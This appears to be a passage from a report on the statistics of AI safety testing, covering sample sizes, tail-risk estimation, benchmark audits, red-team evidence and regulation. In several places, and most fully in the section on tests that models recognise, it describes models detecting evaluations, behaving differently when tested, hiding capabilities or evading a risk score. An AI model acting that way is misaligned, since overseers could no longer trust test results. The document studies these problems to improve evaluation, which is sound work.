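| Model and template | 4 answers per vote | 8 answers | 16 answers |
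|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |

For gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers per vote, the number of samples needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 7. Voting helps because it removes scattered errors and leaves the ones the model makes consistently. A safety evaluator can't rely on this, because one harmful answer is a violation even if all the others are refusals. The reductions with few answers per vote are therefore probably a better guide to safety testing than the factor of 156.

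The estimates were precise, with a standard error usually around 1% of the error rate. On one template, the error rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three models were more than 99.9% accurate on that template, but none reached 99.999% (five nines). The 99% confidence intervals relied on a normal approximation, which does not guarantee a valid bound. Kim and colleagues checked the intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times, and reported only settings where about 99% of the intervals contained the true rate. An evaluator testing a new system could not make this check because the true rate would be unknown.

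The method also works only when the model makes some errors. When a model made none on a template, Kim and colleagues instead used the ordinary exact bound, which was 0.00053%.

### Making the model itself less safe

Importance sampling can also work on a model's answers instead of the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model. The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

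Each of these estimates covers a single prompt and requires access to the model's weights. Even an accurate estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to another. For one harmful question to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%.

For still rarer events, the search may find nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models that produce a particular word on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the word, so its estimate was zero. They instead searched among the model's internal states, moving towards the rare event in stages. If there are six stages and each has a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, the event has a probability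 of one in a million. Another method tended to overestimate the probabilities, which made it less accurate on average but better when underestimates counted as much worse errors than overestimates. Neither method gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability.

With many criteria, the evaluator has to find the dangerous region for each one. Suppose there are 20 criteria, and the evaluator can make each one's trigger 50 times more common by sampling from a distribution that targets it. The evaluator then draws half of a shared sample from ordinary use and divides the other half equally among the 20 targeted distributions. If the triggers do not overlap, each is only 1.75 times as common in the shared sample as in ordinary use. With 100 criteria, the figure falls to 0.75, so each trigger is less common than in ordinary use. Using a separate sample for each criterion keeps most of the benefit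 of targeting, but the evaluator can no longer reduce the amount of testing by grading one sample on all criteria.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used each test prompt's chance of producing a violation to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger deployment:

1. They measured the probability p that each test prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour.
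2. They converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They took the ten highest scores and plotted each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored higher.
4. They fitted a straight line and extended it to rarer prompts.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 0.034% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1.8%. Then −ln p has halved from 8 to 4. If the trend continues, it will fall to 2 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts (a p of 14%) and to 1 for the riskiest of 100,000 (a p of 37%).

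Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

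The forecasts had no confidence limits and relied on the assumption that the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* later made accurate forecasts using estimates of the risk of any harmful answer. But it used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased prompts to predict the other 70%, so the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set.

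A later test on toxic prompts from real chatbot conversations went worse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

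Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to a line that curves when it should be straight and partly to rare kinds of prompt missing from the test. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains no attacks, its highest scores come from ordinary prompts and give little information about the attacks.

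They address this by training the model so that its risk scores follow a straight line. In that experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the model also became safer. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of real risk. For example, a model might learn to reveal a secret later in its reply, where the score doesn't detect it.

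An evaluator with 20 criteria needs 20 separate forecasts. If each had a 34% chance of being too low, about seven would be too low on average, and the evaluator would not know which. The method can show which criteria need more testing, but it cannot justify a certificate with a stated α.

### How much is a red-team campaign worth?

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. A skilled attacker may find failures in an hour that thousands of fixed prompts would miss. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), such searches reveal where a model breaks but not how probable the prompts that break it are in a stated distribution. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, since the attacker may not have been skilled enough.

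Kaur measures the value of a failed campaign by comparing how likely the campaign was to succeed against an unsafe system with how likely it was to succeed against an acceptable one. Suppose these probabilities are 90% and 10%. The campaign then fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. For comparison, Kaur considers fixed prompts that draw a violation from an unsafe system once in 1,000 times and from an acceptable one once in 2,000. About 4,400 clean results on such prompts would shift the odds by the same factor.

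A high success rate against unsafe systems does not by itself make a campaign's failure strong evidence that a system is acceptable. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five such campaigns provide less evidence than one of the first kind. All these rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

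A campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial because the prompts all draw on the same skills and ideas. If the attacker does not know the trick that would work, all 100 will probably fail. The 90% success rate also applies to the whole campaign. Applying it to each prompt would shift the odds by a factor of nine 100 times, which would greatly overstate the evidence from one person's failed attempt.

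To use this method, the evaluator must first measure the success rates. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If twelve independent campaigns all succeeded against that model, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be 78%. Two failed campaigns against a new system would then be enough for an α of about 5%, assuming that the new system, if unsafe, is as easy to attack as the control. That assumption is false if the new system recognises the test and hides what it can do. Measuring the success rate against acceptable systems requires models known to be acceptable, and it may be harder to establish that a model is acceptable than that it is dangerous.

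Without the control, two failed campaigns provide very little evidence, because the exact 95% upper bound on the campaign's success rate against the new system is 78%. The result also doesn't bound the violation rate in ordinary use, so it cannot show that a system meets a threshold of one in 1,000.

With 20 criteria, the evaluator needs attackers and positive controls for each, since an expert in chemical weapons may know little about stealing personal data. The chance of a false fail also grows with the number of campaigns. If each campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding against an acceptable system, that system has an 81% chance of passing two campaigns, but only a 1.5% chance of passing 40 (two for each of 20 criteria). For a 95% chance of passing all 40, each campaign could have only about a 0.13% chance of succeeding against an acceptable system.

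### Proving part of the system safe

If the evaluator can prove that violations are impossible in most uses, only the remaining uses need testing. Let w be the share of uses that the proof does not cover. After n clean results from those uses, their violation rate is at most 3/n, so the rate across all uses is at most 3w/n. The number of samples needed falls by a factor of 1/w.

In the running example, a proof that covers 90% of uses leaves a w of 0.1. The violation rate among the remaining uses can then be as high as 1%, and showing that it is no higher takes 299 clean uses instead of 2,995. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give an example with a threshold of one in a billion. Sampling alone would take three billion clean runs, but a proof that leaves a w of 0.001 would reduce that to three million. If w is below the threshold, no sampling is necessary.

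Ray and Thakkar built a tool that does this for ordinary computer programs. It divides the possible inputs according to the program's own branches and uses an automated solver to try to prove that each part is safe. The tool samples from the parts that the solver cannot decide. In their example, the solver proves that the program is safe for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. Each sample from the remaining inputs is about 176 times as informative as a sample from all inputs.

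The tool has to generate inputs directly in the unproved part. An evaluator who draws ordinary inputs and discards those the proof covers must generate 1/w inputs for each useful one, which cancels the benefit if generating inputs is most of the work. The tool also uses its results so far to determine when to stop, so it needs confidence intervals that remain valid whenever it stops, and these require somewhat more samples.

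The tool found the exact rate for 59 of 126 programs from a software-verification competition. Plain sampling found no exact rates, but it gave a narrower interval than the tool on 62 of the programs. The combination helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the inputs.

The guarantee requires a known input distribution and a program that the solver can analyse, and the current tool handles only deterministic programs with fairly simple arithmetic. A large language model is far outside that range, but an evaluator may still be able to prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. If that software gives an AI agent access to a payment system in only 1% of sessions, and the evaluator proves that the agent cannot make payments in the others, then w is 0.01 for the criterion on unauthorised payments.

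One proof can cover several criteria if their violations all require the same action. For example, blocking an agent's network access could rule out both sending personal data to outsiders and attacking other computers. The agent could still give weapon instructions to its user, so w is still 1 for that criterion and the evaluator needs the full sample.

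## Do present AI safety evaluations test enough for the claims made?

Most public safety benchmarks have enough prompts to rule out a violation rate of one in 100, but too few to rule out one in 1,000. Their prompts also differ from what users usually ask, and models can often recognise them as tests. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 settles how much testing is enough.

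### The size of public benchmarks

Kaur audited eight widely used test suites, each with 250 to 2,100 prompts. For five of them, the table gives the chance that a system with a violation rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000 would produce a clean result, and the 95% upper bound on the violation rate that a clean result would support.

| Suite | Prompts | Clean result at 1 in 100 | Clean result at 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound |
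|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | effectively zero | 12% | 0.14% |

If an AI system failed on one in 100 prompts, seven of the eight suites would have a more than 95% chance of detecting at least one failure. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to do the same for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

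Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms and nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system has a given violation rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is one in 100, finding no violations on AdvBench multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, it multiplies them by only 1.3, so an evaluator who started with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at 44%.

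Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench gives a 23% chance of detecting that drop, and the largest of the eight suites gives 59%.

These calculations assume violation rates because developers publish few real ones. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. The table therefore compares the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. It also treats prompts as independent, which overstates the evidence from suites built from templates.

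DualChem, a newer benchmark of similar size, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI, which built it with a US government centre, found that models answer about half of the questions correctly and usually answer even when they recognise the possible misuse. For behaviour this common, 600 questions are enough to estimate its rate to within about four percentage points. But if a future model gave no dangerous answers, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers would still be 0.5%, five times the threshold in the running example.

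### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers sometimes report that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed every attempt at a task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reanalysed published evaluations of this kind and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time, and the evidence is that it failed all 50 test attempts. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8%, so 50 attempts are too few to support the claim, even with no successes. The developer would need 299 attempts with no successes.

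Testing each task only once can also miss damage that an AI agent causes in some runs but not others. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks. The smallest model caused irreversible damage on seven tasks and the most capable on only one, though the models came from several families, so training as well as capability could explain the differences. The most capable model caused harm in about 16% of runs of its one damaging task. An evaluator would therefore have about an 84% chance of missing the harm with one run and a 25% chance with eight, and would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Since evaluators don't know beforehand which task is dangerous, they would have to run all 20 tasks 18 times each, or 360 runs in total.

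### Missing numerators and denominators

Readers can calculate a bound only if the developer reports how many violations occurred and in how many trials. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with both numbers. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated. Kaur calls this review preliminary.

The only complete result is the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so if each of the four prompts drew at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The 2.8% upper bound on the rate per prompt is also a conservative upper bound on the rate per response, because the share of harmful responses cannot exceed the share of prompts that draw at least one.

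Kaur proposes that developers publish the number of trials and violations for each hazard, along with an upper confidence bound and what counts as a trial. Developers already have most of this information. Kaur's list also includes items that are harder to provide, such as the correlation between related prompts and the success rate of the same test against a model known to be dangerous.

### How AILuminate sets its grades

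AILuminate has more prompts than any of the suites in Kaur's audit. For version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, MLCommons lists 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. Developers can tune their systems on the practice set without seeing the official one, which keeps development data separate from certification data. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives a total of 59,624 prompts for the whole family of benchmarks, including a draft test of resistance to attacks.

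Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, which is a violation rate below 0.1%. The others depend on a reference score based on two of the safest small open-weight models:

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

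If the reference had a violation rate of 2%, a system with a rate of 0.9% would be graded Very Good, even though its rate is nine times the limit for Excellent. As the reference models improve, the system could drop to a lower grade without any change in its behaviour.

The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, so an Excellent grade on one hazard requires zero violations. Even then, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit. A system exactly at the limit would have zero violations 37% of the time, and one at twice the limit 13.5% of the time. These chances are well above an α of 5% because the grade depends on the observed rate instead of the upper confidence bound. Still, a system with a violation rate one-tenth of the limit on every hazard would get Excellent on all 12 only 30% of the time, even with a perfect grader.

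The overall grade pools all 12,000 responses, which makes it a compensatory rule. A system could get an overall Excellent with 11 violations, even if all 11 were on weapons and made up 1.1% of the responses in that category. A buyer would see this only in the separate hazard grades. A system with a true overall violation rate of exactly 0.1% would get an overall Excellent about 46% of the time. To limit that chance to 5%, MLCommons could allow at most six violations.

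MLCommons warns that the benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a good result does not show that a model is safe. The warning is sensible for real use, because the prompts are artificial, each test is a single exchange, and the imagined user is at most moderately skilled at getting around safeguards. A clean result on 1,000 prompts does still give an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts of that kind.

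The published grades are also incomplete. MLCommons names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that it left out because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. If providers with poor results are more likely to opt out, the published grades will make AI systems look safer than they are.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that will turn benchmark results into a risk label for buyers and other non-specialists. The announcement gives no sample size or error rate for the label. A label with only one overall grade would have the same weakness as the pooled score.

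### A proposed two-stage certificate

Once an authority has set the acceptable failure rate, Levy and Perl would have testers check a system against it with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA was designed for systems that sort inputs into categories, such as recognising an obstacle in a camera image. It works as follows:

1. The tester makes many small random changes to one input.
2. For each changed input, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
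3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they do not, tries to transform them so that they do.
4. The tester uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen limit, which counts as a failure.

gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error based on the Hoeffding bound.

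The fitted distribution lets a tester estimate failure rates too low to observe directly, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumed shape of the distribution holds. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal assumption does not hold everywhere, for example in language models with random typing errors in their prompts. They cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exactly calculated values for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Those networks had only about 300 neurons, and exact calculation is not feasible for large models.

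The Hoeffding margin is also too wide for thresholds as strict as 0.1%. The method accounts only for random changes, so a certificate would not cover deliberate attacks, which are a major cause of violations in chatbots. A regulator could still separate setting a threshold from testing against it, since that does not depend on these tools, and use the exact bounds for rare violations instead.

### What the EU AI Act and the White House accord leave open

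Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, must go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and Levy and Perl found no technical method in it for checking whether a system meets such a limit, so the law doesn't determine a sample size for testing. They also cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that most providers certify themselves.

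The EU has given developers more time to prepare by postponing the AI Act's requirements for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Private assessment is also growing. The British Standards Institution now offers to test finished applications built on language models for correctness, toxicity and other qualities. These tests include the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, so they are closer to real use than tests of the model alone.

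Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

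Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not prescribe a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. The companies are to develop standards together. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

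Until those standards specify numbers, two auditors could in good faith approve very different systems. One auditor might run 300 prompts per hazard and accept no violations. A system that violates on one in 1,000 prompts would then pass on a given hazard 74% of the time. The other auditor might run 9,154 prompts per hazard and accept up to four violations, and the same system would pass on a given hazard 5% of the time.

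### Searching for violations that nobody listed

A list of criteria covers only the violations that someone thought of. In their study of GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues also looked for unforeseen types in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. They set a statistical limit as follows:

1. They sampled about 700,000 replies from the second and third weeks after release.
2. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample.
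3. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and divided an α of 5% among them, which gave 0.5% each.
4. They calculated the rate at which a type would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. A type that common would appear 20 times on average, so the limit was 20 in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 replies.

The audit found no new type. Under these assumptions, no unforeseen type occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies.

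Dividing α was stricter than this claim required. If a new type exceeds the limit, the audit can wrongly report that none does only if it misses that type, so the reasoning behind the intersection-union test applies. Using the full 5% would have lowered the limit to 2.2 per 100,000, with no assumption about the number of types. The researchers would have needed to divide α if the audit had found one new type and they wanted to claim that it had missed no others.

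The assumption about the audit matters more. Ten cases among 700,000 replies are easy to overlook, especially if nobody knows what to look for. If the audit detected only types of misbehaviour that appeared at least 50 times, the limit would rise to about 10 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one earlier case. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have found a new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 before release, but that misbehaviour was fairly common.

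The sample also left out business customers, software that connects to the model directly, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. The conversations took place after release, so OpenAI could not have used the limit when deciding to release GPT-5.4. A simulation of the same size could provide a limit before release, but that limit would hold only for the simulated conversations.

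Even a valid limit of this kind allows many violations. A type of violation with a rate just below the limit would occur about 2,900 times in 100 million replies, and ten such types could together affect 29,000 replies.

### From test prompts to real use

A test that finds no violations bounds the violation rate in real use only if we assume something about how real requests differ from test prompts. For example, if no request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If 5% of real requests are of a kind that the test never includes, and the rest are distributed as in the test, the 0.1% bound becomes 5.1%, because the system might violate the criterion on every untested request.

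Kaur measured how much two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used two measures of similarity, one based on words and one on meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to real requests. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use.

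The benchmarks' designers wanted prompts from people seeking harmful help, who make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so this gap does not show that the benchmarks are bad. They might closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than making benchmarks larger. Even prompts worded like real attacks might produce different violation rates.

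A model's rate of unsafe answers can be far higher on test prompts than in real use. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of those about violence, more than 1,200 times the share of its replies in real use that were unsafe in that way (about 0.014%).

None of the four GPT-5 models in the study gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, but all four did in real use, at rates from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Finding no unsafe answers in the test is consistent with rates this low, but the test also did not detect that the rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

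The rate for GPT-5.4 corresponds to about 32 flagged replies among 700,000. If the replies are independent and the grader is accurate, the 95% upper bound is about 6.1 per 100,000. This is more than 90 times lower than the bound from an AdvBench result with no violations, even though the larger sample contained some. But the GPT-5.4 rate covers all ordinary use, in which few people ask for extremist content, so it does not show how often the model complies when someone does.

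Evaluators can also use test results to predict whether a problem will become more or less common after an update. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results from the simulated conversations gave the correct direction in 12 of these cases, and results from the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six errors with the difficult prompts were on extremism, where every result was zero.

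Outside evaluators rarely have access to recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's own recent data. That may be accurate enough to show that a rate is far below a threshold, but not that it is just below. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

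### Tests that models recognise

Even prompts on the right subjects can produce misleading results if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all traditional tests as tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model read GPT-5.2's written reasoning to check whether it mentioned being tested when not asked.

In two groups of tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others would oversee or score it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% and 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, the rates on every measure were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

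Many tests are easy to recognise from their format. The model's reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or instructions to write the answer to a file called "solution.py". Recognising a test does not by itself change the result, but the researchers' monitor flagged thoughts about being tested as influencing the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

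Even if a system fails to recognise a few test prompts, those prompts may not be enough to reveal its violations. Suppose a system violates a criterion in 1% of real uses, ten times the threshold in the running example, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its violation rate in the test is 0.01%. It then has a 74% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 results with no violations, the same chance as a system whose violation rate in real use is a tenth of the threshold.

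More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are harder to build for agents, which act on files, websites and other software. Williams and colleagues used an AI model to imitate the responses of such tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator was given the original session, the matching code and other information. A more capable model might still notice a difference, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates.

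## Can finite testing show that no criterion is violated at all?

Testing a sample of uses cannot show on its own that a system has no violations, because any finite clean record is also consistent with a small violation rate. Showing that there are none requires other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a hard limit on what the system can output. Even then, the conclusion covers only the criteria on the evaluator's list.

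### Three meanings of "no violations"

A developer who says that a system has no violations could mean one of three things:

- *Threshold claim*: the violation rate on every criterion is below its threshold.
- *Lifetime claim*: the system will commit no violation in a stated number of future uses, such as the next million.
- *Zero claim*: no possible input makes the system commit a violation.

In the running example, 2,995 clean uses per criterion are enough for the threshold claim. For the lifetime claim, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many clean uses as the planned lifetime, or 58 million for a million uses, to be 95% confident that the chance of no violations over that lifetime is at least 95%.

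No sample size is large enough to show that the violation rate is exactly zero. The 95% upper bound on that rate falls to about three in a billion after a billion uses without a violation, but it never reaches zero.

Even a violation rate of exactly zero would not show that no violation is possible, because the rate covers only the uses that occur in the stated distribution. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 words. People will send only a tiny fraction of them, but an attacker may still find one of the others.

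Establishing that no criterion is violated at all would be very valuable, because the evaluator would no longer have to show that the test prompts resemble real ones. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) explains that software without faults never fails, whatever mix of inputs it receives.

### Laplace's rule and the next million uses

A Bayesian evaluator calculates how probable these claims are by starting with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible violation rate before the test, and updating it with the results. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this method in the 18th century to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day on record. He treated every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand.

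With this uniform prior, the probability that the next m uses are clean after n clean uses is the average of (1 − p)^(n + m) over all violation rates p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n:

(1/(n + m + 1)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean uses, the next use has a 99.97% chance of being clean. The next 3,000 have a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next million have a 0.3% chance. Raising the chance for the next million to 95% would take about 19 million clean uses. This is less than the 58 million above because this calculation averages over the possible violation rates, while the earlier one uses the highest rate that the data allow.

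For any fixed n, the formula falls towards zero as m grows. Because a uniform prior covers infinitely many possible rates, it gives a rate of exactly zero a probability of zero, and no number of clean uses can raise it. Laplace added that anyone who understands why the sun rises can be much more confident than the record alone would justify. Similarly, understanding how an AI system works could justify more confidence than its test record alone.

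### Giving some weight to a rate of exactly zero

An evaluator who thinks a system might be perfect can put some prior weight on a rate of exactly zero. The result depends heavily on where they put the rest. Every row of the table is based on the same 3,000 clean uses.

| Belief before the test | Probability that the rate is zero | Probability that the next million uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0% | 0.3% |
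| 10% zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 10% zero, otherwise one in 1,000 | 69% | 69% |
| 10% zero, otherwise one in a million | 10% | 43% |

In the second row, the evaluator is 99.9% sure that an imperfect system would violate the criterion at a rate of more than once per 1,000 uses. Since 3,000 uses without a violation make such rates implausible, a rate of zero is almost the only explanation left. But this is a strange belief about a system trained to avoid violations, because training that did not remove them all probably made them rare.

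A system that never commits a violation and one that commits a violation once in a million uses would both almost certainly produce 3,000 uses without a violation, so a test of that length barely changes the odds between them. Raising the probability that the true rate is zero from 10% to 95% would take about 5.1 million clean uses. If the alternative were a rate of one in a billion, it would take about 5.1 billion.

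For an ordinary language model, even 10% may be too generous. It picks each word at random from a list in which every word has some probability, so a harmful answer is rarely strictly impossible. Developers often cut the least likely words from the list, but this does not necessarily remove every harmful answer.

To show that none of 20 criteria is ever violated, testing must show that all 20 violation rates are zero. If each rate independently has a 10% prior probability of being zero, the prior probability that all 20 are zero is one in 10^20. After 3,000 uses per criterion with no violations, this probability rises to 94% if the evaluator initially considered all non-zero rates equally likely, but it hardly changes if the only non-zero rate considered possible was one in a million. A shared cause could make the prior probability that all 20 are zero much higher, but never higher than that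 of the single rate least likely to be zero.

### What engineers learned from life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago because their limit was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

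By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered two ways to shorten such tests. Their main example allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, so a failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear.

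One way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The other way is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli estimated from data on six programs that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

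Chatbots are easier to test quickly because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so testing three billion outputs might be feasible. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that when faster computers make huge tests possible, other doubts become more important, such as whether failures are correctly identified. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and there is a separate 1% chance that the grader misses all of its violations. Even after an unlimited number of clean results, the system still has about a one in 900 chance of being unsafe.

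In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also tried a Bayesian calculation. Starting from a prior meant to express ignorance, they found that a program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. If engineers want an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000, they practically have to believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

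That belief could come from a developer's record. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next, or 92% after ten successes. This assumes the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if an AI developer changes its training methods with each model. The record is also uncertain, because an earlier system that seemed perfect may have had very rare failures.

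### Finding the worst prior that fits the evidence

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the evaluator states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and does not have to choose a complete prior. The calculation then finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on the method, starts from the view that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

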